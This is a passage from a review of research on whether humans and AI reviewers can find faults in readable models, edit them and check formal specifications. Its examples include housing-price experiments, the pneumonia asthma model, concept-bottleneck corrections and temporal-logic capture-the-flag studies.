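Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first two experiments, people predicted the model's price just before giving their own estimate. Those who could see two coefficients usually predicted a high price, which may have influenced their estimate. The fourth experiment dropped the prediction step and the effect remained, so this can't be the whole cause. The other explanation is information overload, in which the numbers distract people from the odd flat. If so, a warning should remove the harm, and it mostly did.

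The fourth experiment showed only two coefficients and a constant, which seems too little to cause "overload". People may instead have found the price more convincing because they could see a simple calculation behind it. The warning told them to take the unusual layout into account, which would counteract either problem. For the smaller flat, the drop from −0.35 to −0.16 could also easily be chance. The harm appeared in three separate experiments, so it is well supported, but its cause is less certain.

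The model priced ordinary flats more accurately than the participants did, so they would have done better to copy its price. But people who saw a model with two coefficients followed it no more closely than people whose model had eight hidden ones. Those who saw the two coefficients reported slightly more confidence in the model in the first experiment (0.23 standard deviations), but the difference shrank to 0.07 in the second.

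The third experiment measured reliance in another way, by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's price:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, weight of advice did not differ significantly between the group with two visible coefficients and the group with eight hidden ones. Telling people that the price came from a human expert made no significant difference either.

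### Why seeing the logic is not enough

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) give a general argument that a model's logic can't reveal its errors to someone who knows nothing about the task. Let f(x) be the right answer for a case x and g(x) the model's answer, so the model is wrong when the two differ. They use "explanation" to mean anything computed from g alone, including a printout of g itself. The argument has three steps.

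1. Before the reader sees the model's answer, the explanation can help to predict it, because it contains information about g.
2. Once the reader has seen g(x), what remains unknown is whether it is right. If there are only two possible answers, knowing this is the same as knowing f(x).
3. For a new case, the explanation contains nothing about f(x) beyond what x and g already provide. A reader with no other knowledge can do no better than accept g(x).

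Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and is checking a program that sorts articles by topic. The program highlights the word "basketball" in an article and files the article under sport. The alien can learn to predict that articles containing this string of characters will go under sport, but cannot tell whether they belong there.

The third step assumes that the model already gives the best answer it can from the information it contains, but real models often don't. A medical decision tree might have an end point based on only three training cases, and anyone who knows some statistics would distrust it without knowing any medicine. A rule set might contain two rules that contradict each other. So readers can catch some faults in how a model was built without knowing the subject, but the argument does apply to a fault like a wrong price for a bathroom.

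Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that readers can use. The first is about relevance, such as knowing that a model that predicts reoffending shouldn't use race. The second is about mechanism, such as knowing that more education shouldn't raise the predicted risk. Somebody else can write this knowledge down as a requirement, so an auditor doesn't have to remember it.

Bastani and colleagues in effect did this in a second part of their study. They showed students a readable approximation of a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. They said that in theory the program's action shouldn't depend on the cart's position, and asked the students whether the model satisfied this. It didn't, probably because the cart always started from about the same place in training. A majority of students answered correctly, both when the model was a tree and when it was a set of rules.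 The students were given the relevant knowledge about the task in the question, and could check the model against it because they could read the model's structure.

The diabetes tree contained a fault that took more specialised knowledge to understand. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classified those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that the pattern arose because these patients had been to a doctor, who may have advised them on how to reduce their risk.

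The records were consistent with this, since patients in that group with no previous visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs preventive care might therefore withdraw that care from people who were low risk only because they were already getting it. A ranking of the inputs by overall importance would have missed the problem, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40. The tree showed the problem because it shows which patients each condition applies to.

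Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000. Participants saw the person's age and education, a model's answer, and a highlight on the input the model had supposedly relied on. For 106 of them, the inputs were labelled "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the real names. This fits the argument, since the first group had nothing to judge the answer by and mostly accepted it.

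Seventy of the people who saw real names believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model's answer fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 91 per cent of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84 per cent if it highlighted age. When the answer went against their beliefs, agreement fell to 25 per cent or less. The explanation therefore had a real but small effect on agreement, much smaller than that of the answer itself.

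The model and its answers were invented, so the experiment measured agreement and not success at finding errors. Chen and colleagues say the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. It also suggests a risk that people will accept an explanation because it matches their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, partly because people who invent a stay are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who dismissed the word as irrelevant would have ignored good evidence.

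The experiments with flats fit the argument but complicate it. Participants did know something about flats, since in the first two experiments people without a model priced the two-bathroom flat more accurately than people with a model. On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the coefficients had both that knowledge and the model's logic, yet they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see the logic. To catch mistakes like this one, readers need knowledge of the task, but something also has to prompt them to use it.

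The argument doesn't affect most audit questions. Whether a lending rule uses the applicant's sex, or whether the car's rule ever lets it proceed when "pedestrian" is true, are questions about g, which a reviewer can answer from the structure and a written requirement. The reviewer needs f to find out where the model is wrong about the world.

### Reading too much into a readable model

A reviewer can also draw conclusions that a model doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a decision tree or a logistic regression that estimates the risk of a disease. Each person saw the model in four forms: the model itself, a bar chart of each input's importance, a map of how the output changes as two inputs vary, and a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the output.

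For each form, people judged one statement that the display could settle and one that it couldn't, for which the right response was "cannot infer". A chart of importance, for example, may rank insulin highly without showing whether more insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk. People understood the chart and the map best, but were also most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from these two. Those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the display.

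The full model was harder to understand but misled people less, which is a reason to give auditors the rules themselves and not only a summary. If a vendor replaces a page of rules with an attractive chart, reviewers may understand the chart better but form more false beliefs about the model.

Asking reviewers whether they understand a model can't replace testing them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people learned to predict an AI's decisions about graphs from highlighted regions, which were partly wrong for some participants. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their success only when the highlights were fully correct, and even then only some of them predicted much better than chance. The study tested highlights rather than readable models, but reviewers of a concept layer face a similar difficulty because they usually don't know beforehand how far they can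 trust what they are reading.

### Trained auditors and AI reviewers

Most participants in these studies were members of the public who spent less than an hour on the task and looked at one case at a time. An auditor may have days, and can read the whole model, choose which cases to try and run a solver. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model in one domain, and that experts might behave differently.

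The researchers' own experimental design is a good reason to expect a difference. To find flats that the model would misprice, they read its coefficients, saw that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, and made up flats with too many bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the same coefficients made participants worse at catching the mistake, but their job was to price a flat. The researchers were looking for a weakness in the model, which is much closer to what an auditor does.

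The diabetes study suggests that auditing may take two kinds of expertise. Graduate students in machine learning know what a decision tree is, but few would know whether nail infections are related to diabetes. The physician did know, and could explain the pattern once the tree had made it visible. However, this evidence comes from an interview with one doctor about one tree. It shows that an expert can explain a suspicious pattern, but not how many of these patterns experts would find on their own.

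AI reviewers would have different weaknesses from human ones. People struggled to remember thresholds and do sums, but a language model that can run code can calculate any of these models' outputs exactly and search for the smallest input change that would alter them. GPT-4o had trouble with long printouts in tests by Singh and colleagues, but it is far behind the models of late 2026, and the tests covered working out what a model does, not judging whether it is right.

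The argument by Chen and colleagues is about information, so it applies to AI reviewers too. Unlike the alien, a language model has learned about flats, cholesterol and much else from text. But if someone replaced the input names with x1 and x2, it would be in nearly the same position as the people who saw "feature A" and "feature B". It may also have learned the same errors as the system it reviews. If a similar model wrote the hybrid's rules, for example, the reviewer may miss a mistake that a doctor would spot.

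To make models easy for AI agents to read, Singh and colleagues' agents designed them to do well on questions about their outputs. A model could score perfectly on such questions and still price bathrooms absurdly. A better test would repeat the flat-pricing experiment with AI reviewers. They would see the model's price, with its coefficients visible or hidden and with real or meaningless names, and then give their own estimate. If the reviewers stayed closer to $1.5 million when they could see the coefficients, they would have the same weakness as people.

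### When structure helped

Readable structure helped people predict a model's output most when the model was short and they could see it. Trees worked better than weights when the data had sharp thresholds or people had to calculate an exact answer, while weights worked better when the relationships were roughly linear and people had to work from memory. When the order of the rules mattered, even trained readers made mistakes that they mostly avoided with a tree.

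Structure helped readers find mistakes when they had a specific expectation to check it against, as the students did with the cart and the physician did with the nail infections. It also helped the researchers who read the coefficients to find a weakness. It did not help people judging one case at a time. Visible coefficients did not make participants better at correcting a large mistake in any of the four experiments with flats. Participants who saw the coefficients and were warned, or made their own estimate first, did only about as well as those who couldn't see the coefficients.

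Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that decision aids should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own judgement first, and show the model's workings only on request. They didn't test the last suggestion. An auditor could adapt the second with almost no extra work. For example, a traffic engineer who lists every situation in which a car must stop before opening the driving rule is much more likely to notice that it omits stop signs.

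## Correcting a component after reading it

A traffic engineer who notices that the driving rule omits stop signs can add them in a few seconds:

pedestrian ∨ red_light ∨ stop_sign ⇒ stop

But the camera network has no output called "stop_sign", so somebody has to train one. The new rule is also faulty, because the car will stop at the sign and stay there as long as the sign is in view.

Correcting a component is the strongest practical test of an audit, because the reviewer has to find a real fault by reading, change the part responsible and get the intended result without causing new faults.

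### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

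The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without it, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would therefore have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

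The neural networks had almost certainly learned from the same records that asthma lowers risk, but no single weight in a network represents this. The researchers could have found the effect by switching asthma on and off in the input, and could have removed it by retraining. They rejected the networks because they didn't know what other errors to look for. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

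Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project. It has one graph for each of 46 inputs and ten more for pairs of inputs. Its prediction is a sum:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + the ten pair terms

Log-odds express a probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)). The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846.

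The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. Suppose a patient's log-odds of death would be −2.2 without the asthma term, which is a 10 per cent risk, and the term contributes −0.5. The model then predicts a risk of about 6 per cent. Setting the term to zero brings the prediction back to 10 per cent, and redrawing it as +0.5 raises it to about 15 per cent. Because the model adds its terms together, either edit leaves the other terms unchanged.

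Caruana and colleagues also found faults the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. They checked and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because every normal heart rate had been recorded as zero.

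This is the leading success for readable structure, and it passes most of the test. Reading the model exposed a dangerous fault, and a doctor can remove it knowing exactly how each prediction will change. It is harder to show that the new predictions are right. The old records can't show how asthmatics would fare without intensive care, and Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, notes that collecting the data needed would be unethical. The correction could even lower accuracy on the old records, because the asthma pattern was real in them. Doctors therefore have to use their judgement to decide whether to set the asthma term to zero or to a positive value.

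The method of correction matters too. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining the model will change the graphs for related inputs. An engineer who deleted the asthma column and retrained could therefore shift part of its effect to "wheezing", where a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it.

Their second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. They looked at only the six most important terms for each of three patients. That can explain a prediction, but it would probably miss a dangerous term that affects other patients.

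### Tools for redrawing the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models with a mouse. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, smooth it, make it rise steadily or delete its effect. The program recalculates accuracy after each edit, shows which kinds of patient the edit affects, and keeps a history in which users can explain their changes or undo them.

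A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children. Predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the curve there so that a very sick child with a temperature in that range wouldn't miss treatment.

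In another edit, the physician removed the bumps from the curve for fast breathing but kept a level stretch. That stretch covers many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but probably don't have sepsis. A straight line would have looked tidier but erased it.

The team also edited the pneumonia model, removing the asthma effect and raising the predicted risk for people over 100, which had dropped to that of people about 30 years younger. In the sample they used for checking, the change for people over 100 affected 28 patients, disproportionately women, and produced two new false alarms. The team accepted this because it was more worried about denying care to old people who needed it. People who live that long may really be more resilient, so the edit reflects a view about which error is worse as well as medical knowledge.

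Seven data scientists who tried the program on a loan model disagreed about such choices. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt relative to their income were less likely to repay. Five participants thought this made sense, because these applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of them raised these applicants' scores anyway. One argued that other inputs already covered experience with credit, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first.

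All seven gave the program the highest rating for enjoyment, but one worried that it would let people add whatever relationship they wanted. Enjoyment and accuracy on old data don't show whether an edit leads to better decisions about patients or borrowers.

### Data scientists who missed planted faults

Caruana also co-authored a much less encouraging study, *Interpreting Interpretability*. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a task for 11 others at a large technology company. The task used 1994 census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000.

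| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age replaced by 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees listed under three names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into four wide bands | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the model would work today | 10 |
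| Too few cases to learn from | A request for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Six participants had an additive model with its graphs. The other five had a boosted-tree model and SHAP, a program that explains predictions with Shapley values. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues asked about each affected input and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem.

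Most participants noticed two problems, but finding these required hardly any reading of the model. Each of the 11 participants could have found four faults planted in the data, but together they found 11 out of a possible 44, or 25 per cent. Yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One participant with an additive model saw that being 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Someone with no expertise in economics could have doubted that people suddenly earn more at 38.

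Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw displays with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for use. Across all the groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Hardly anyone could accurately say what the scores on the graphs meant (5.6 per cent for the explanations of single predictions, and 1.9 per cent for each of the other two kinds of display).

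People who used additive models answered factual questions about the displays more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. People with more machine learning experience were more cautious about deployment. The study had no group without displays, so it can't show whether reading the model helped. It does show that most professionals who look at a readable model can miss a fault that is visible in it.

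### Correcting one case at a time

In a system with a concept layer, a reviewer can correct a symbol instead of a rule. *Measuring What Matters* gives the example of a network that reports dots on unmarked skin. The user sets "dots" to absent, and the rest of the model recalculates its answer, as the stop rule would in the driving system. This corrects only the current case, so the network will make the same mistake on the next similar image, whereas an edit to the asthma term applies to every later patient.

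Some reported gains are large. The models in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classify an image from a written caption. Adding one concept typical of the correct class raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 classes that each model most often got wrong. On photographs of flowers, accuracy rose from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent. The result shows that concepts affect the output. But the experimenters used the right answer to choose the concept, so a reviewer who doesn't already know the flower couldn't make the same correction.

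An example in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) is closer to what a reviewer would do. A model labelled a picture "barbershop" because it had strongly activated the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture had no such sign. Setting that concept to zero corrected the label, and anyone looking at the picture could have made this correction.

Few reviewers have time to check every concept, so *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a second, tree-based model to suggest which ones to check. In one customer review, it flagged a concept that the review didn't contain, and correcting that one concept fixed the predicted rating.

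#### How a true correction can make the answer worse

Suppose the driving network again reports the woman with the pram as "red light yes, pedestrian no", so the car stops for the wrong reason. A reviewer checking the traffic light sees that it is green and changes "red light" to false. Now both symbols are set to false, so the car drives at the woman. The correction was accurate and the rule is sound, but the false red light had been compensating for the missed pedestrian. Correcting "pedestrian" as well would make the car stop again.

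In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often partial corrections raise the average error. They trained bird classifiers with 50 named concepts and an extra channel for unnamed information, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. One training method rewarded good answers once all 50 concepts were correct. It worked when every concept was corrected, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the average error was at some point higher than with no correction.

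A training penalty for any correction that raises the error reduced this to 51.4 per cent and left accuracy at about 78 per cent. Harm was more common when the named concepts left more of the task unexplained. Verghese and colleagues think the final layer learns to rely on particular combinations of predicted concepts and unnamed information, so a correction can create a combination that never occurred in training.

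The 91.2 per cent sounds worse than it is, because even a tiny increase in average error counts as harm. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it. An increase of 0.0054 is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right species by about 0.995. But an average can hide serious harm to a few images, as with the pram.

The success of the penalty is also less clear than it seems. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separate the effects of correction:

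error after correction = error before correction + harm − help

Suppose two models both start with an error of 0.50. In the first, harmful corrections add 0.05 to the error and helpful ones remove 0.20, leaving 0.35. In the second, harmful corrections add only 0.01, but helpful ones remove only 0.08, leaving 0.43. A hospital that chose the second model because corrections harmed it less would get worse diagnoses after correction. A model that ignored corrections would show no harm, but its error would stay at 0.50.

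Lai and colleagues found this pattern in models that use a radiologist's descriptors to judge breast ultrasound images. They compared training on the average correction with training on the worst one, starting both models from the same uncorrected predictions. Training on the worst correction reduced harm, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced help by more. They also tested the penalty from Verghese and colleagues on 80 sets of bird concepts. Harm fell and error rose in all 80, and almost all of the added error was already there before any correction. Worse starting predictions make corrections look less harmful by comparison.

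#### When people make the corrections

In most such experiments, software replaces the wrong concepts with the true ones. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people make the corrections. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs with help from a concept model that was right about seven of them. The clinicians could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's diagnosis update.

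Seven of the clinicians used the sliders. They made 93 changes, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who didn't. About half the changes appeared to be attempts to explore how the model responded rather than to correct it.

In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model, and 23 of the 52 who could change its concepts did so. Across the two studies, people often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's answers improved only for a blackjack model that Furby and colleagues had deliberately made inaccurate. Neither study found a significant gain in people's own accuracy from making corrections. Both were too small to rule out a useful gain, but they give little reason to expect that gains from automatic corrections will carry over to people.

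### Rules whose reasons nobody wrote down

When experts write the rules themselves, a reader may not be able to tell whether an odd rule is a fault. The medical program MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight. Anyone can read and apply the rule, but Clancey (1983) points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that it doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

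Clancey found the problem while building GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. MYCIN could explain how it used a rule. If it asked whether a patient was a "compromised host" and the user typed WHY, it replied that the answer would help establish whether the patient was immunosuppressed. Further questions led to whether the patient was taking steroids, and then to which organism was causing the infection. But MYCIN couldn't explain why any of these rules was correct.

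*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they know the reason for it. A doctor might accept stained teeth if a child had a deadly infection and no other drug would work. The reason also shows when to change the rule, for instance if chemists developed a form of the drug that didn't settle in bone. Someone who has only the rule can't safely break or change it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey gives the age as seven instead of eight, and a reader couldn't tell from the rule which is right.

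Some of MYCIN's structure was also easy to break by accident. The order of conditions within a rule could matter a great deal, and some rules existed mainly to control when others ran. When several rules led to the same kind of conclusion, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. Someone who reordered a rule's conditions could therefore change how the program behaved without altering any medical fact.

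Asking the experts later may not help. Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. By 1993, Clancey saw such explanations as records of why somebody wrote a rule, which help others improve it but don't prove it correct. The editing history in GAM Changer can serve the same purpose. Without a note explaining the asthma edit, a later data scientist might restore the faulty asthma term because it makes the model more accurate on old records.

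Keeping such records takes more work when there are many rules and they change often. In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts belonged in a customer's computer order and how they fitted together. It had thousands of rules, and engineers had to keep revising them as the company's products changed. If a system has 5,000 rules and 40 per cent of them change in a year, its engineers alter about eight every working day. Someone who later finds a strange rule about a cabinet has to work out whether it is a mistake or was right for a model the company no longer sells.

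## Reviewing formal specifications and computer-checked proofs

The corrected stop rule leaves the car stuck at a stop sign because the rule can't refer to time. A specification in temporal logic can, so an engineer might require that whenever a stop sign comes into view, the car stops within five seconds and moves off within the next twenty. A program can check a model of the car against this requirement, so nobody has to trace the rules by hand. But the requirement is dangerous because it makes the car move off even if someone is still crossing, and a model that does so will still pass the check.

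Engineers call the program's job verification, which means checking that a system meets a stated requirement. Validation means judging whether the requirement is what people actually want. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, regard validation as work for people, and quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them. This is an expert's generalisation, not a count of accidents. If it is even roughly right, most of the risk remains after a proof that software meets its specification, so it matters a great deal whether people can find faults in a specification by reading it.

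### A formula that looks right and permits a loss

Temporal logic adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "always" and F means "eventually" (the letters stand for "globally" and "finally"). Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses these operators without numbers. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time bounds and can refer to measurements such as speed. For example, G₀₋₃₀(speed < 50) means that the speed stays below 50 from step 0 to step 30, and F₀₋₃₀(flag) means that the player is at the flag at one or more of those steps.

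Suppose a blue robot plays capture the flag on a grid. It starts at home and has 30 steps to fetch the flag and bring it back, without ever standing next to a red player. The red players don't move. An engineer writes (∧ means "and"):

F₀₋₃₀(flag) ∧ F₀₋₃₀(home) ∧ G₀₋₃₀(not next to red)

In words, the robot gets to the flag, gets home and keeps clear of red. But the robot is already at home at step 0, so the middle condition is true before it moves. It can walk to the flag, stay there until time runs out and lose, without breaking the specification. A correct version puts one "eventually" inside the other:

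F₀₋₁₅(flag ∧ F₀₋₁₅(home)) ∧ G₀₋₃₀(not next to red)

The inner time limit starts when the robot is at the flag, so the robot must get home after that, by step 30 at the latest. Every plan that satisfies this formula wins, but no plan can satisfy it on a map where the flag is more than 15 steps away.

### Sixty-two people look for the losing plan

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people could find faults like this one. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases chosen at random from a set of 60. Every case consisted of a capture-the-flag map and a specification in STL, and there were three possible answers:

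- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy it.
- Some plan satisfies it and loses.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

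Participants did lean towards that answer. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that permitted a loss. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is the worst way for an auditor to fail, because the review is meant to find plans that lose.

The specification's format didn't significantly affect people's accuracy, whether it was a raw formula, indented English with no logical symbols, or a decision tree. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem, although people tended to prefer the English. Longer formulas weren't significantly harder either, but all of them were short, with between 17 and 49 symbols.

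Participants with more experience in formal methods were slightly more accurate (correlation 0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Across all participants, confidence was less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so a reviewer's confidence that a specification was safe was almost no help in judging whether it was.

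The task was new to all participants, and none had a solver, although a program could have answered every question because winning this game is easy to define. Hurley and colleagues, who used a similar game, say that it stands in for aims that are harder to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. An auditor who can state the aim exactly should use a program to compare it with the specification, so these results apply mainly to aims that the auditor cannot state exactly.

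Siu and colleagues also checked the basis for other researchers' claims that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited research on human understanding to support it, and none involved asking anyone other than the paper's own authors to interpret a specification.

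### Whether practice with examples helps

A year later, Hurley and colleagues reported an accuracy of 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The two tasks were different, so the increase from 45 per cent does not necessarily show an improvement.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Aim of the game | Bring the flag home | Reach a goal within 30 steps |
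| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| Accuracy | 45% | 65% |

People scored 12 points above random guessing in 2023 and 15 points above it in 2024. In the 2024 study, Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who appeared to have given up, which probably raised the average. They also used longer specifications, which may have lowered it. So the two figures don't show that people got better at the task.

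The new experiment tested whether people judge a specification better after trying out plans. One group only read the specification. The other two had to draw plans on the map before answering. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three winning plans that satisfied it, and to call it invalid, they had to draw one losing plan that satisfied it. For one of these two groups, software rejected any plan that broke the specification.

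The readers scored 62 per cent, the people who drew plans without feedback 66 per cent, and those with feedback 67 per cent. These differences weren't significant, although drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The results rule out a dramatic benefit, but a useful one is still possible, because with only 13 to 15 people left in each group the experiment would have missed a true gain of ten points more than half the time.

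Many people misread the specifications. When no software checked the plans they drew, 34 per cent of the plans broke the specification. But reading a specification correctly was not enough to judge whether it was valid. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn plans that satisfied it. They had found three winning plans that satisfied the specification, but that did not rule out a losing plan that also satisfied it.

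One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught without breaking the specification, they checked whether it could run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for such cases, or having software generate them automatically. They also wonder whether lawyers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes in their work, might do better than experts in logic.

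### Common misreadings of temporal logic

People also make mistakes with much simpler formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a talk in which two of the researchers heard a roboticist explain LTL incorrectly. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic. The researchers first collected typical mistakes from 90 students, then tested three more groups, all with some training in LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

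| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Turn a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Reading the formulas was easier than writing them, which is encouraging for auditors. But the formulas were short, and even the researchers misread about one in seven. Translating one formula into English is also much easier than working out everything a specification permits, which participants had to do in the capture-the-flag experiments.

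The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". In LTL, a formula without a time operator applies only to the first moment. If an engineer writes the stop rule as "pedestrian ⇒ stop", the car has to stop only if a pedestrian is there when the run begins. The correct version is G(pedestrian ⇒ stop), where G means "always". A traffic engineer who knows what the rule is for may well read the missing "always" into the first version, but a verification program checks the formula exactly as written.

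People misread "until" in LTL because its everyday meaning is different. "The car waits until the road is clear" doesn't normally imply that the road will ever clear, but the LTL version is true only if the road eventually clears. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud got this wrong. Others thought that the car must stop waiting as soon as the road clears, which the LTL formula doesn't require.

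Similar problems occur with Z, an older notation for specifying software. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in Z often relied on everyday reasoning instead of logic when a specification was about real-world things, so meaningful names sometimes made their reasoning worse. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. In another study, by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a formal specification course were right 89 per cent of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about incompletely specified operations.

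A program called LTL Tutor teaches people to avoid these mistakes. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues explain in *Eventually, Understanding* that it bases the wrong options in its multiple-choice questions on known misconceptions, so a learner's wrong answer shows which one to correct. They assess the program by whether learners get more of its questions right over time, which is not a direct test of whether they can find a fault in a real specification.

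### Judging examples instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues recommended asking people to choose the right specification from several, instead of asking whether a single one is right, and showing them examples of the behaviour a specification allows. PICK, a 2026 tool that Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, does both. They designed it for people who ask an AI model to turn a request into formal notation and can't easily check the result.

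Suppose someone wants a formula for "the red light is on at exactly one moment". An AI model proposes several candidates, including these two:

- F(red ∧ from the next moment on, never red)
- (not red) until (red ∧ from the next moment on, never red)

PICK looks for a sequence that satisfies one candidate but not the other, such as off, on, on, then off forever. The upper formula accepts this sequence because the light is on at the third moment and never again. The lower one rejects it because the light is still on after it first comes on. The user only has to say whether the sequence fits the request. Here the answer is no, because the light is on twice, and this counts against the upper formula. PICK drops a candidate after two such answers and continues until one or none is left.

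Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on text patterns (regular expressions) and on access policies, which state who may do what with a file or machine. Each group had 50 people. One group chose directly from the list of candidates, and the others judged examples with the list either visible or hidden.

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
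| Words with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
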